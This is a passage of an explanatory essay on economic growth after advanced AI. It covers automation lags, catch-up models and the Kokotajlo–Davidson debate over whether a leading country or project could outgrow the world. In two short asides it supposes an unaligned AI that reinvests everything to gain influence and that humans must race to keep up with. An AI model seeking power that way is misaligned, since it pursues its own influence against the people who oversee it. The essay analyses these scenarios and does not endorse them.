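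Low wages are another reason, because they make automation less worthwhile. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, replacing a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle saves the employer $15,000, while replacing one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi, loses $48,000. Finally, machines need reliable electricity, internet connections, skilled managers and preferably an existing factory. China already has robots making cars, so a better robot can replace an old one, whereas Zambia would have to build the car industry first.

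All of these except the kind of work enter the model through a single ratio, the cost of doing a task by machine divided by the cost of doing it by hand. A firm automates the task when the ratio falls to one. Suppose the ratio for some task has just reached one in a rich country and is still ten in a poor one, and that machine costs halve every three years. In the poor country the ratio is five after three years, 2.5 after six and 1.25 after nine, and it reaches one just before the tenth year. In general,

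L = (halving time of machine costs) × log₂(cost disadvantage),

and 3 × log₂(10) is 9.97 years. The difficulty of the task cancels out, because a harder task reaches the threshold later in both countries. Every task is therefore late by the same ten years, which is why one fixed lag can describe the whole transition.

The Seattle wage is 32.5 times the Lilongwe wage, which would give a lag of 15 years if robots cost the same in both cities and the workers were equally productive. Latham-Proença uses a smaller ratio because the workers usually aren't equally productive. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what a Seattle accountant earns but also process fewer accounts in a year, so the cost per account differs by much less.

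However, Latham-Proença says he cannot estimate the tenfold disadvantage directly. He suggests using the formula in reverse, to work out what disadvantage a ten-year lag would imply. The ten-year figure comes mainly from the past spread of computers, mobile phones and the internet, so it is no more reliable than the assumption that robots will spread in a similar way.

The lag depends on the logarithm of a country's cost disadvantage, so it is hard to shorten. Halving the disadvantage, for example by removing tariffs on robots and fixing the power supply, shortens the lag by only three years, whether the disadvantage started at a factor of ten or 100. At the model's final growth rate, though, those three years would make the country about 60% richer.

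### Whether the lag is really fixed

The lag also depends on how quickly machine costs halve. If they halved every year instead of every three years, the country with a tenfold disadvantage would automate 3.3 years late rather than ten. The transition in the leading economies would shrink from 15 years to five. If growth still ended at 18%, the delayed country would keep 59% of the income it would otherwise have had, rather than 20%.

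Latham-Proença points out this dependence himself and calls the combination of a fast takeoff and a long lag "internally strained". In his model, the lag is constant across tasks as long as costs fall at a steady rate. If the whole process went faster, the lag would fall below ten years, so on this point the model supports the opposite view, that copying speeds up along with growth.

A truly fixed delay has to come from things outside the formula, which describes only when automation becomes profitable. Firms then still have to install the machines and reorganise around them. If a country is short of dollars, electricity or engineers, cheaper robots won't bring them sooner. Latham-Proença thinks enormous returns would speed up adoption where firms lack only a good reason to adopt, but might do little where capacity is short. If robots were scarce, manufacturers would sell them first to high-wage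 countries, where buyers can pay more, and the lag could even grow.

Assuming a constant lag may also overstate the follower's prospects. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of Coefficient Giving's post, objected that many countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions. Those that did catch up usually began by selling goods made with cheap labour and reinvesting the earnings, a route that automation could close. Latham-Proença concedes that it is probably too optimistic to assume every country eventually gets the full boost.

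Trade could partly offset the losses of countries that fall behind. The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026), which models the effects of AI across the OECD and G20 economies, finds that countries slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports made with it. Coefficient Giving accepts that exports would also help, but expects demand to be mostly for minerals, energy and tourism, since automated factories in the leading countries would undercut cheap labour elsewhere. Cheaper imports also raise a country's living standards more than its share of world output.

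The model predicts no lag between two equally rich groups if both pay the same for machines and labour, because the cost disadvantage is then one and its logarithm is zero. A wealthy group trying to keep up with an unaligned AI wouldn't face Malawi's cost disadvantage, so its delays would have to come from secrecy, the time needed to build and install things, or its own caution.

### Estimates with little or no acceleration

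None of this matters much if growth stays near its present rate. The Nobel prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual productivity growth by only about 0.07 percentage points. He argues that most of the tasks AI can now affect are of low value, or AI cannot yet do them reliably, or both. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, rounds this to 0.1 points and remarks that people might not notice the difference. If American growth rose from 2% to 2.1%, the doubling time would fall from 35 years to 33, and a one-year lag would still reduce a follower's relative size by about 2%.

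*AI meets trade* gives a wider range, with AI adding between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country. Even the top of that range would only raise 2% growth to about 3%, at which rate income per person doubles in 24 years.

The most detailed evidence on expert opinion comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, somewhat above the 2% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term.

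The respondents also gave forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a probability of 14% on average. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the forecasters with outstanding records expected 4.0% and the AI specialists 5.3%. These figures were quite uncertain, and the median AI specialist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth above 9.3%.

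The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity after they came into use. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population, trade wars and political instability could cancel some of the gains. Several economists also doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has ever done so.

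### Estimates with a large acceleration

The high estimates assume that machines can do all the work. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), computers gradually take over more complex tasks as computing power grows, and growth depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get. If there is no limit, people always have something left to do, and in one version of the model growth continues at roughly its current pace (Korinek, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, 2024). If there is a limit, machines reach it in 20 years in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios and in five years in another.

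Growth then settles at 18% in their example. The rate is the yield on machinery, minus the wear on it and an allowance for people's impatience to consume, divided by a number that reflects how strongly they prefer steady consumption:

(0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04)/2 = 0.18.

The result is sensitive to the yield, which is the amount of output each dollar of machinery produces in a year, assumed here to be 50 cents. If the yield were 30 cents, growth would be 8% and the doubling time almost nine years. If it were a full dollar, growth would be 43% and the doubling time about 19 months. Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of the yield for an economy of robots, data centres and automated mines, so he borrowed the 18%.

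Growth also depends on how much the owners reinvest. In Korinek and Suh's example, the owners invest 56% of output because they want to consume the rest. If they reinvested everything, the same machines would give growth of 40% and a doubling time of about 21 months. An owner who cared mainly about future influence, as an unaligned AI might, would have good reason to reinvest everything.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many such models and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if machines did no research. If AI automates research as well, growth may not settle at any constant rate, because better technology raises output, which pays for more AI systems to do research and improve the technology again.

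Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds a similar loop in history, with people in place of AI. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began having fewer children, and growth in the leading countries has been steady since. AI could restore the loop because a richer economy can always build more computers. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year is plausible this century, though far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

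Whether the loop produces runaway growth depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for an economy with several fields of research, in which progress in one field makes the others more productive. Growth keeps accelerating if these gains across fields, together with the extra money a larger economy spends on research, outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

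A singularity here is a date at which output in the equations becomes infinite. No real economy would get there, but the equations show how the effect of a lag changes as the date approaches. Suppose, for illustration, that output is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. A follower one year behind is then 83% of the leader's size when the leader has five years to go, 50% when it has one year, and 8% when it has one month. The doubling time in such an economy keeps shrinking, so a lag that made little difference for years could reduce the follower to a small fraction of the leader's size within months.

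Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that automating research would probably cause an explosion of technology, though perhaps later than expected. Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In practice, extra researchers help only if the work can be divided into parts that they can do at the same time and then put together. Automation would supply far more researchers than any field has ever had to organise.

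### What each forecast implies for a follower

The table converts the main figures into doubling times and two kinds of loss. The fourth column shows the loss for a follower whose whole economy is one year behind the leader's. The last column shows the loss for a country in Latham-Proença's scenario, whose growth rises from 2% to the rate shown, but ten years late.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time | Loss from a one-year lag | Income left after a ten-year delay |
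|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% baseline plus Acemoglu's estimate for AI | 2.1% | 33 years | 2.1% | 99% |
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% | 28 years | 2.4% | 95% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 years | 3.4% | 86% |
| Forecasters with outstanding records, rapid AI progress | 4.0% | 18 years | 3.8% | 82% |
| AI specialists, rapid AI progress | 5.3% | 13 years | 5.0% | 73% |
| AI specialists' one-in-ten high case, rapid AI progress | 9.3% | 8 years | 8.5% | 50% |
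| Full automation | 18% | 4 years | 16% | 20% |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 23% | 9% |

Under the economists' forecasts, a one-year lag hardly matters, and even a ten-year lag costs a country less than a sixth of its income. A one-year lag causes heavy losses when the economy doubles every year or every month. That requires growth well above the 18% example, as in Binder's estimate for a self-reproducing economy or in the models where research speeds up further research.

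Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Acemoglu estimates what AI will do over about ten years, given the tasks it can affect now, while Korinek and Suh describe what would follow if it could do everything. They could both be right. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tried to connect the two approaches with a model that both economists and AI researchers could use, and found that it produced surges of growth more easily than they had expected.

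The survey's rapid scenario is harder to reconcile with the high estimates, because the economists still expected 3.5% growth when told to assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks. In Latham-Proença's formula, 3.5% growth corresponds to automating only about a sixth of the work that people now do, and the AI specialists' 5.3% to about a third. The economists evidently expect most of what AI could do to go unused for decades. Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagree about the long run mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they differ on how soon it will arrive. Faster progress in AI would therefore not resolve their disagreement by itself.

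The most common reason economists give for expecting modest growth is slow diffusion, which is also a delay in copying, but within a single economy. If American firms take 30 years to adopt what AI makes possible, American growth never reaches 18%, and a foreign country that is ten years late loses little. Growth can reach 18% only if firms in the leading country adopt new machines quickly, and whatever lets them do so might help firms elsewhere too. Losses are large only if adoption is fast inside the leading economy and slow outside it. Poor infrastructure and expensive credit could slow adoption in Mali, but it is less obvious what would slow it in a country as rich as the leader.

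This problem affects Kokotajlo's argument less. A project can build up a lead in secret research or in weapons before the wider economy has adopted anything, so GDP could be growing at 3% while the technology that matters for power improves much faster. His argument depends on the doubling time of the leading projects' own capabilities, which the growth forecasts do not measure.

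## The view that copying speeds up along with growth

In his original argument, Kokotajlo assumed that a lead would keep most of its length in calendar time while research ran 10 or 100 times faster. He withdrew that assumption in January 2021, writing in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. Many commenters had attacked that step of the original essay, but as far as he could tell, none had noticed the mistake.

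### Leads counted in ideas and leads counted in time

A project's lead in ideas is the number of ideas it has that its rival lacks. Its lead in time is how long the rival will take to reach the project's current stock of ideas. Kokotajlo illustrates the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they gain speed, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they are on the motorway. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed.

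Most projects also learn from what others publish. Suppose 90% of the leader's new ideas are public. Those ideas then provide 90% of the leader's acceleration, and they speed up the follower by the same amount. The leader's advantage in capability grows slightly, but the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level shrinks a great deal.

Suppose the leader gains ten ideas a year, nine of them public, and its rivals gain only those nine. The leader is 27 ideas ahead, so its lead is three years. If research everywhere then becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 90 ideas a year and could cover 27 ideas in less than four months. Three years later the leader has added 30 secret ideas and is 57 ahead, but its lead is less than eight months.

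To stay three years ahead at the new pace, the leader would need 270 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a period is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He told one commenter this is a "strong automatic force" against a decisive strategic advantage, to the extent that many projects share in the progress.

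Another commenter asked whether the power to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model a bit janky. If the commenter is right, a shorter calendar lead may give as much power as a longer one did before. The leader is 27 ideas ahead whether its rivals need three years or four months to find them. A lead measured in ideas is also roughly a lead measured in doublings, provided each doubling of output takes a similar number of new ideas. If the lead in time and the doubling time both fall tenfold, the lag in doublings and the follower's relative size stay the same.

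This doesn't rescue the original argument, though. Kokotajlo had guessed that dominance takes a lead worth 30 years of industrial-age progress, which is 270 ideas in the example. Just after the acceleration, the leader still has a lead of only 27, so it must accumulate another 243. At ten times the old pace, it adds ten secret ideas a year and needs 24 years. At 100 times the old pace, it needs about two and a half years, assuming that nothing leaks and that its rivals have no secrets of their own. So the scenario is still possible at the fast end of his range, or if one project does much more than a tenth of the work. Kokotajlo suggests that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He reports that Christiano finds such a lead plausible for a major nation but not for a company.

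### Earlier accelerations

Hanson finds some historical support for the idea that leads shrink. *History of Transition Inequality* compares how much the first groups to adopt each faster way of growing gained over everyone else. At most a few thousand early humans seem to have been the ancestors of everyone alive today, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. The first farmers gained less. Invading farmers seem to have supplied only 20 to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubts that more than half of the people alive today descend from them, so industry multiplied their share, counting descendants, by less than three.

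Hanson offers several explanations in *Outside View of Singularity*. As people got better at sharing information, a useful insight could spread without its discoverers replacing everyone else. Regions also came to depend more on each other, so Britain, which began the Industrial Revolution, did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. He also considers whether a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If it does, a follower falls behind by the same proportion at any rate of growth.

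The number of descendants is a poor measure of power, however, and Hanson accepts that Western Europe gained more in GDP. According to Forethought, Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. One of Hanson's readers objected that farming and industry were easy to reverse-engineer, whereas a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers and sell only access to the AI.

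### Copying after AGI

In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson thinks diffusion is the most convincing reason it might not. He is considering a world with AGI (AI that can do the work people do) in which the United States is ahead.

One of Davidson's reasons is that followers can copy what leaders had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek likewise built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Followers can also buy access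 to a model and train another on its outputs, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

His other main reason is trade. AGI would give American companies abundant mental work, which is most valuable when combined with labourers, machines and raw materials, most of which are abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to make robots with the machines their factories already have. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Even if they don't, the robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there too. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose a lot of revenue, and perhaps lose their customers to Chinese rivals.

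Fast growth also makes it more expensive not to sell. Kokotajlo thought investors might support a secretive project for a few years. In an economy that doubles every year, an investor whose wealth stayed flat for three years would be left with an eighth of their original share of the economy. When Christiano pressed a similar point, Kokotajlo conceded that the project's backers could soon be poor compared with everyone else, though he thought a government could avoid this by taxing the growing economy to fund the project.

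Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson, replying that once AI does most of a project's research, hardly anyone is left who could leak its secrets, and a foreign government has nowhere to place a human spy. He thinks the owners could stop their AI systems from leaking far more easily than anyone could silence an industry full of people. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but suspects they account for only a small part of diffusion. In the case of o1, he thinks rivals learned more from what OpenAI sold and published. Employing fewer people would do little to slow that kind of learning unless the company also stopped selling its products.

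Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier does the same kind of work but starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed, but only for countries with equally good AI. If Germany, France and Brazil all had it, he said, technology might spread almost 100 times faster when progress was 100 times faster. But he was imagining a leader with far better AI than anyone else. German engineers without such AI would take months or years to understand a new product, as they do now. AI six months behind the leader's would be quicker, but he roughly estimated that the leader's AI would do research about 100 times faster than that, and by the time the follower had copied a product, it would probably be obsolete.

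Davidson conceded that copying could then be too slow. But he expects the gap in AI to close once software improvements run out, which would give followers time to catch up if factories and robots still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial phases to overlap. Neither has much evidence, and Davidson says he is less sure about diffusion than about any other part of his essay. They agree that copying keeps pace with invention only if the copiers have AI about as good as the inventors'.

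### Closing a fixed fraction of the gap

Lags can shrink without anyone getting better at copying. In the model with which Nelson and Phelps replaced their fixed lag, the follower closes a fixed fraction c of the gap each year:

yearly improvement = c × (leader's level − follower's level).

A follower that is far behind has more to copy, so it improves faster. If the leader grows at a constant rate g, the follower eventually grows at g as well. Its yearly improvement is then g times its own level. Setting the two expressions for the improvement equal gives

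g × follower's level = c × (leader's level − follower's level),

and therefore

relative size = c/(c + g).

The levels here are levels of technology, and relative size follows them if output is proportional to technology. The calendar lag is the time the leader needs to grow by the ratio between the two levels:

L = ln(1 + g/c)/g.

The table shows the result when the follower closes a tenth of the gap each year, so that c = 0.1.

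| Doubling time | Calendar lag | Lag in doublings | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 8.8 years | 0.35 | 78% |
| 1 year | 3.0 years | 3.0 | 13% |
| 1 month | 6.4 months | 6.4 | 1.2% |

From the top row to the bottom one, the calendar lag shrinks by a factor of about 17, but the doubling time shrinks by a factor of 300. The lag in doublings therefore grows, and the follower's share falls to almost nothing. Someone who measured the lag only in years would think the follower was catching up.

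The follower has to fall behind the leader in order to grow quickly, because it gains only a tenth of the gap between them each year. To grow at 69.3% a year, the continuous rate that doubles output annually, it needs a gap 6.93 times its own size, which makes the leader nearly eight times as large. If the doubling time drops suddenly from 25 years to one, the follower shrinks from 78% of the leader's size to 42% in the first year and to 19% by the end of the third.

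A follower that also does research of its own holds on to more. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, apply the model to countries that innovate as well as copy. The relative level then depends on the difference between the two countries' own rates of innovation:

relative size = c/(c + leader's own growth − follower's own growth).

If the follower's own research gives it nine-tenths of the leader's growth rate, and copying closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year, the follower settles at 97% of the leader's size when output doubles every 25 years, 59% when output doubles every year and 11% when it doubles every month. The follower's own research helps a good deal, but at the fastest rate copying is too slow to make up even the remaining tenth of the growth rate.

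### When a wide gap makes copying harder

It may be too generous to assume that a follower always learns faster the further behind it is. A workshop without reliable electricity can't do much with the plans for a chip factory. Benhabib and Spiegel compare the Nelson–Phelps rule with a logistic one, in which copying adds at most c to the follower's growth rate, however wide the gap. A follower without research of its own then settles at

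relative size = 1 − g/c,

as long as g is less than c. If the leader grows faster than that, the follower's relative size falls towards zero. With c = 0.1, the follower keeps 72% when output doubles every 25 years, but loses everything in the long run once the doubling time drops below about seven years.

They tested the two rules on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the logistic one fit the data better. In their model, more schooling helps a country both to innovate and to copy. They estimated that in 1960 a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling for it to keep up with productivity growth in the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had more schooling, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below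 it.

The paper was a preliminary draft, and it states that the count of 22 out of 27 is not a formal test of its model. The data also come from a period in which the leader grew slowly, so they are weak evidence about which rule would hold if output doubled every year. A rich follower with good AI would hardly lack educated labour, but it could lack something else it needs in order to use what it copies, such as chip factories, and the threshold in this model rises as the leader speeds up.

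The choice of rule matters even when the quoted speed of diffusion is similar. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study of competition over AGI, Sytsma (2026) measures the technology gap in logarithms, which amounts to counting it in doublings. His illustrative diffusion rate of 0.14 a year closes half the gap in about five years. In his model the leader's head start in innovation is temporary, and once it ends, diffusion alone would bring the follower level. If the leader instead kept growing at a rate g and the follower could only copy, the gap would settle at g/0.14, which is a fixed lag of 7.1 years at any rate of growth. The follower would have 82% of the leader's size if the leader doubled every 25 years, and 0.7% if it doubled every year.

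### How fast lags have to shrink

Relative size is 2^(−L/T), so it stays the same only if the lag, L, shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, T. In today's economy, where output doubles every 25 years, a follower one year behind has 97% of the leader's size. To stay at 97%, it must cut its lag to about two weeks when output doubles every year, and to 29 hours when output doubles every month. A smaller cut reduces its relative size. For example, if output doubles every year and the follower cuts its lag to about five weeks, it copies ten times faster than before but still falls to 93%.

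In the Nelson–Phelps model, the same condition means that c has to rise in proportion to g. The follower in the table closes a tenth of the gap a year in today's economy. To keep its 78% at yearly doubling, it would need a c of 2.5, enough to close half of a gap that isn't growing in a little over three months. At monthly doubling it would need a c of 30, enough to close half of such a gap in eight or nine days.

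*Agreements Have a Clock* uses a much higher copying rate than a tenth a year. Its follower closes 10.6% of the gap in AI capability each month, or about 1.28 a year in the units used here, and copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. In the Nelson–Phelps formula, a follower that copied at that rate and did no research would have 65% of the leader's size if the leader doubled every year, and 13% if it doubled every month. The rate is an assumption, chosen to fit a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

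Those 12 months also show how a short calendar lag can be misleading. The follower advances quickly while there is a lot to copy, but if the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of new things to copy and must do more and more of the work itself. A group that is six months behind mainly because it copies well would therefore need more than six months to match the leader on its own.

Some parts of a lag would probably shrink as required. If AI does the research on both sides, it can speed up reverse-engineering as well as invention. Construction must also become fast, because an economy can't double every month if its factories take a year to build. A follower could use the same construction methods once it had them. In Latham-Proença's formula for poorer countries, the lag is a fixed number of halvings in machine costs, so it also shrinks as required if those halvings speed up in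 step with growth.

Other parts of the lag might not shrink at all. A follower may have to negotiate a licence, wait for a regulator, or persuade people who want time to think, and these steps won't necessarily go faster when the leader's factories do. Suppose they take one month, and the rest of the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, so that on its own it always leaves the follower 3% smaller than the leader. In today's economy the extra month makes almost no difference, and the follower has 97% of the leader's size. With output doubling every year it has 92%, and with output doubling every month it has 49%.

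## The view that an early lead widens by itself

A follower loses share as long as growth keeps accelerating, even if its lag never changes. Davidson bases the main argument of his August 2025 Forethought essay on this, though he calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively. Sytsma goes further in his 2026 RAND study, in which a leader's advantages in technology, deployment and hardware can reinforce one another.

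### Growth in proportion to size

Davidson considers an economy whose growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles. He expects growth to accelerate after AGI because output could then fund more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output.

An economy of this kind that starts with output Y₀ produces

Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

after t years, where k is a constant that links size to growth. Its growth rate at any moment is kY. As t approaches 1/(kY₀), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and output goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, one kind of superexponential growth.

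Ten years before output becomes infinite on this curve, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year and takes five years to double. One year before, it grows at 100% a year and takes six months to double. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Two economies with the same k but different starting sizes move along the same curve, and the larger one is further along. The smaller one reaches any given size later, by

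L = (1/k) × (1/follower's starting output − 1/leader's starting output).

Nothing on the right-hand side changes over time, so the lag is constant. (Neither economy copies the other here. The lag is simply the time the smaller one needs to grow to the larger one's present size.) Their relative size, however, is

leader's time left/(leader's time left + L),

and this falls towards zero as the leader's time runs out. The table shows a follower that is one year behind.

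| Leader's time left | Leader's growth rate | Time to its next doubling | Follower's relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 5 years | 91% |
| 5 years | 20% | 2.5 years | 83% |
| 1 year | 100% | 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 400% | 6 weeks | 20% |
| 1 month | 1,200% | 2 weeks | 8% |

The follower takes nine years to fall from 91% to 50%, then 11 months to fall from 50% to 8%. To stay at 91%, it would have to cut its lag to about five weeks by the time the leader had one year left, and to three days by the time it had one month left.

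A curve of this shape has some historical support. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that the rate of growth over the past million years had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive. His equations produce hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity. But Kremer's pattern is for the world as a whole, and single countries don't follow it. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, so if the American economy grew at 3% a year, Davidson's equation would have Britain growing at less than 0.4%, more than two centuries behind. Britain does much better because it trades with other countries and uses their inventions. Davidson leaves both out of the basic argument and discusses them later as objections.

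A lead can widen even if output never becomes infinite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument with a slower-growing function, e^(t^n) with n greater than one. If n is two, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. If that amount is one percentage point, a follower one year behind always grows one point more slowly than the leader, and its size relative to the leader's halves about every 70 years. For a follower ten years behind, the gap in growth rates is ten points and the halving time is about seven years.

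### Where the curve ends

Physical limits would end hyperbolic growth before output became infinite, and the growth rate would then stop rising. The follower's size relative to the leader would keep falling for one more lag, until the follower also reached the highest growth rate. That relative size would then settle at 2^(−L/T), where L is the lag and T is the shortest doubling time. So the loss depends on how high the growth rate gets and whether it stays there for at least the length of the lag.

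A footnote to the Forethought essay gives an example in which the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and has more than 99% of their combined output. This holds only after growth has stayed at that pace for 14 years. On the hyperbolic curve, the leader is only about six times the follower's size when it first reaches a two-year doubling time.

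Binder estimates that the shortest doubling time is about a year with existing technology, while Davidson thinks a few weeks is possible at the limits of technology. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, also discusses the thermodynamic limits on physical growth and the organisms that replicate fastest. A follower would fall to 1% of the leader's size with a lag of nearly seven years if the shortest doubling time is one year, or three months if it is two weeks.

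### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, the size of their combined economy is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while everyone else continued, it would be competing against a bloc three times its size, and its own share would shrink.

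A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly take the United States past that point, and notes that the United States and its allies together are already past it. The Forethought essay gives a reason to doubt that the United States could get there by making clever deals with one country at a time. A country with a quarter of world output loses share if it refuses to trade, so it can't credibly threaten to refuse. A bloc with a majority can make that threat, and may accept only trades that leave it able to outgrow the rest.

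A bare majority gives only a short lead, though. Suppose two blocs don't trade with each other, and the larger grows at 5% a year, which puts it 20 years from the end of the curve. The smaller bloc is ten years behind if the larger has 60% of world output, but only about ten months behind if the larger has 51%. If growth levels off at one doubling a year, a ten-year lag would reduce the smaller bloc to a thousandth of the larger one's size, provided growth lasted that long, while a ten-month lag would leave it at 57%. With 51%, the larger bloc outgrows the world in Davidson's sense only if doubling times fall to about a month.

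### The cost of going it alone

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips are made in many steps across different countries, and a United States that cut itself off would have to redevelop the expertise of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden break would cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The United States would still have a majority of world output, and if output doubled every year or every week, it would soon recover. It could also separate gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. He concludes that a country might well accept the lost output in exchange for economic dominance, or use the threat of a break to negotiate a better deal.

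By his own equation, the recovery would take longer than he suggests. The growth rate is proportional to output, so cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third. An economy growing at 100% a year, one year before the curve reaches infinity, would fall back to three years before that point and need two years to regain its former size. He also assumes that every country loses the same fraction of its output. If the United States began with 60% of world output and fell to a third of its former size while the others fell only to half of theirs, its share would drop to 50%.

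Because of diffusion, Davidson thinks the leader could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

### The next faction of 51

Davidson's last objection is that the winners could later divide in the same way. He imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited into the first bloc can foresee this and may prefer a world in which nobody outgrows anybody.

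He suggests several reasons why this might not stop them. People join coups despite the precedent they set. AI might make it possible to commit credibly never to split again. He finds it most compelling that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop half of its economy from breaking away. A commenter on the Forethought essay doubted the point about government, arguing that a government's power over its richest citizens depends on the rest of the population. If nearly all the wealth belonged to a few people who no longer needed anyone's labour, the government might be unable to keep them in the group.

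Outgrowing the world may also not be enough to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet America can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Before such weapons existed, a state's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy. Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country with such a large economic lead would probably develop technology that could destroy its rivals' weapons before they could retaliate, and that a country confined to Earth would matter very little once others had settled space. He called the claim about weapons the more speculative of the two. Nuclear weapons could therefore protect a small state's independence for some time without preserving its share of what people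 eventually control, and the strategy-stealing assumption is about that share.

### Whether six months would be enough

In the comments, Kokotajlo made a stronger claim than Davidson's. He thought it obvious that the United States could outgrow the rest of the world from the lead Davidson described, and that China or perhaps even Israel could do it with a six-month lead, if there were no war or embargo. He assumed AI progress as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote and called his "extremely unconfident best guess".

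He had in mind a lead in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI, and the better AI then makes further improvements faster. Davidson estimated that if the explosion happened in software alone, a six-month lead would give the leader's AI the equivalent of about a million times more computing power. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times faster and are much smarter. He agreed that this would be a far bigger advantage than America has had over China in the past 70 years.

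Kokotajlo's Israeli example shows that an early lead needs other favourable conditions to widen. He first gave Israel 5% of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, then withdrew the example because the Americans would catch up quickly. In the revised version, he stipulated that the United States would reach superintelligence six months after Israel. By then, he thought, Israel would be making large numbers of advanced robots in converted factories and buying rare minerals with its earnings from software, drugs and films. The United States would just be starting to convert its own factories.

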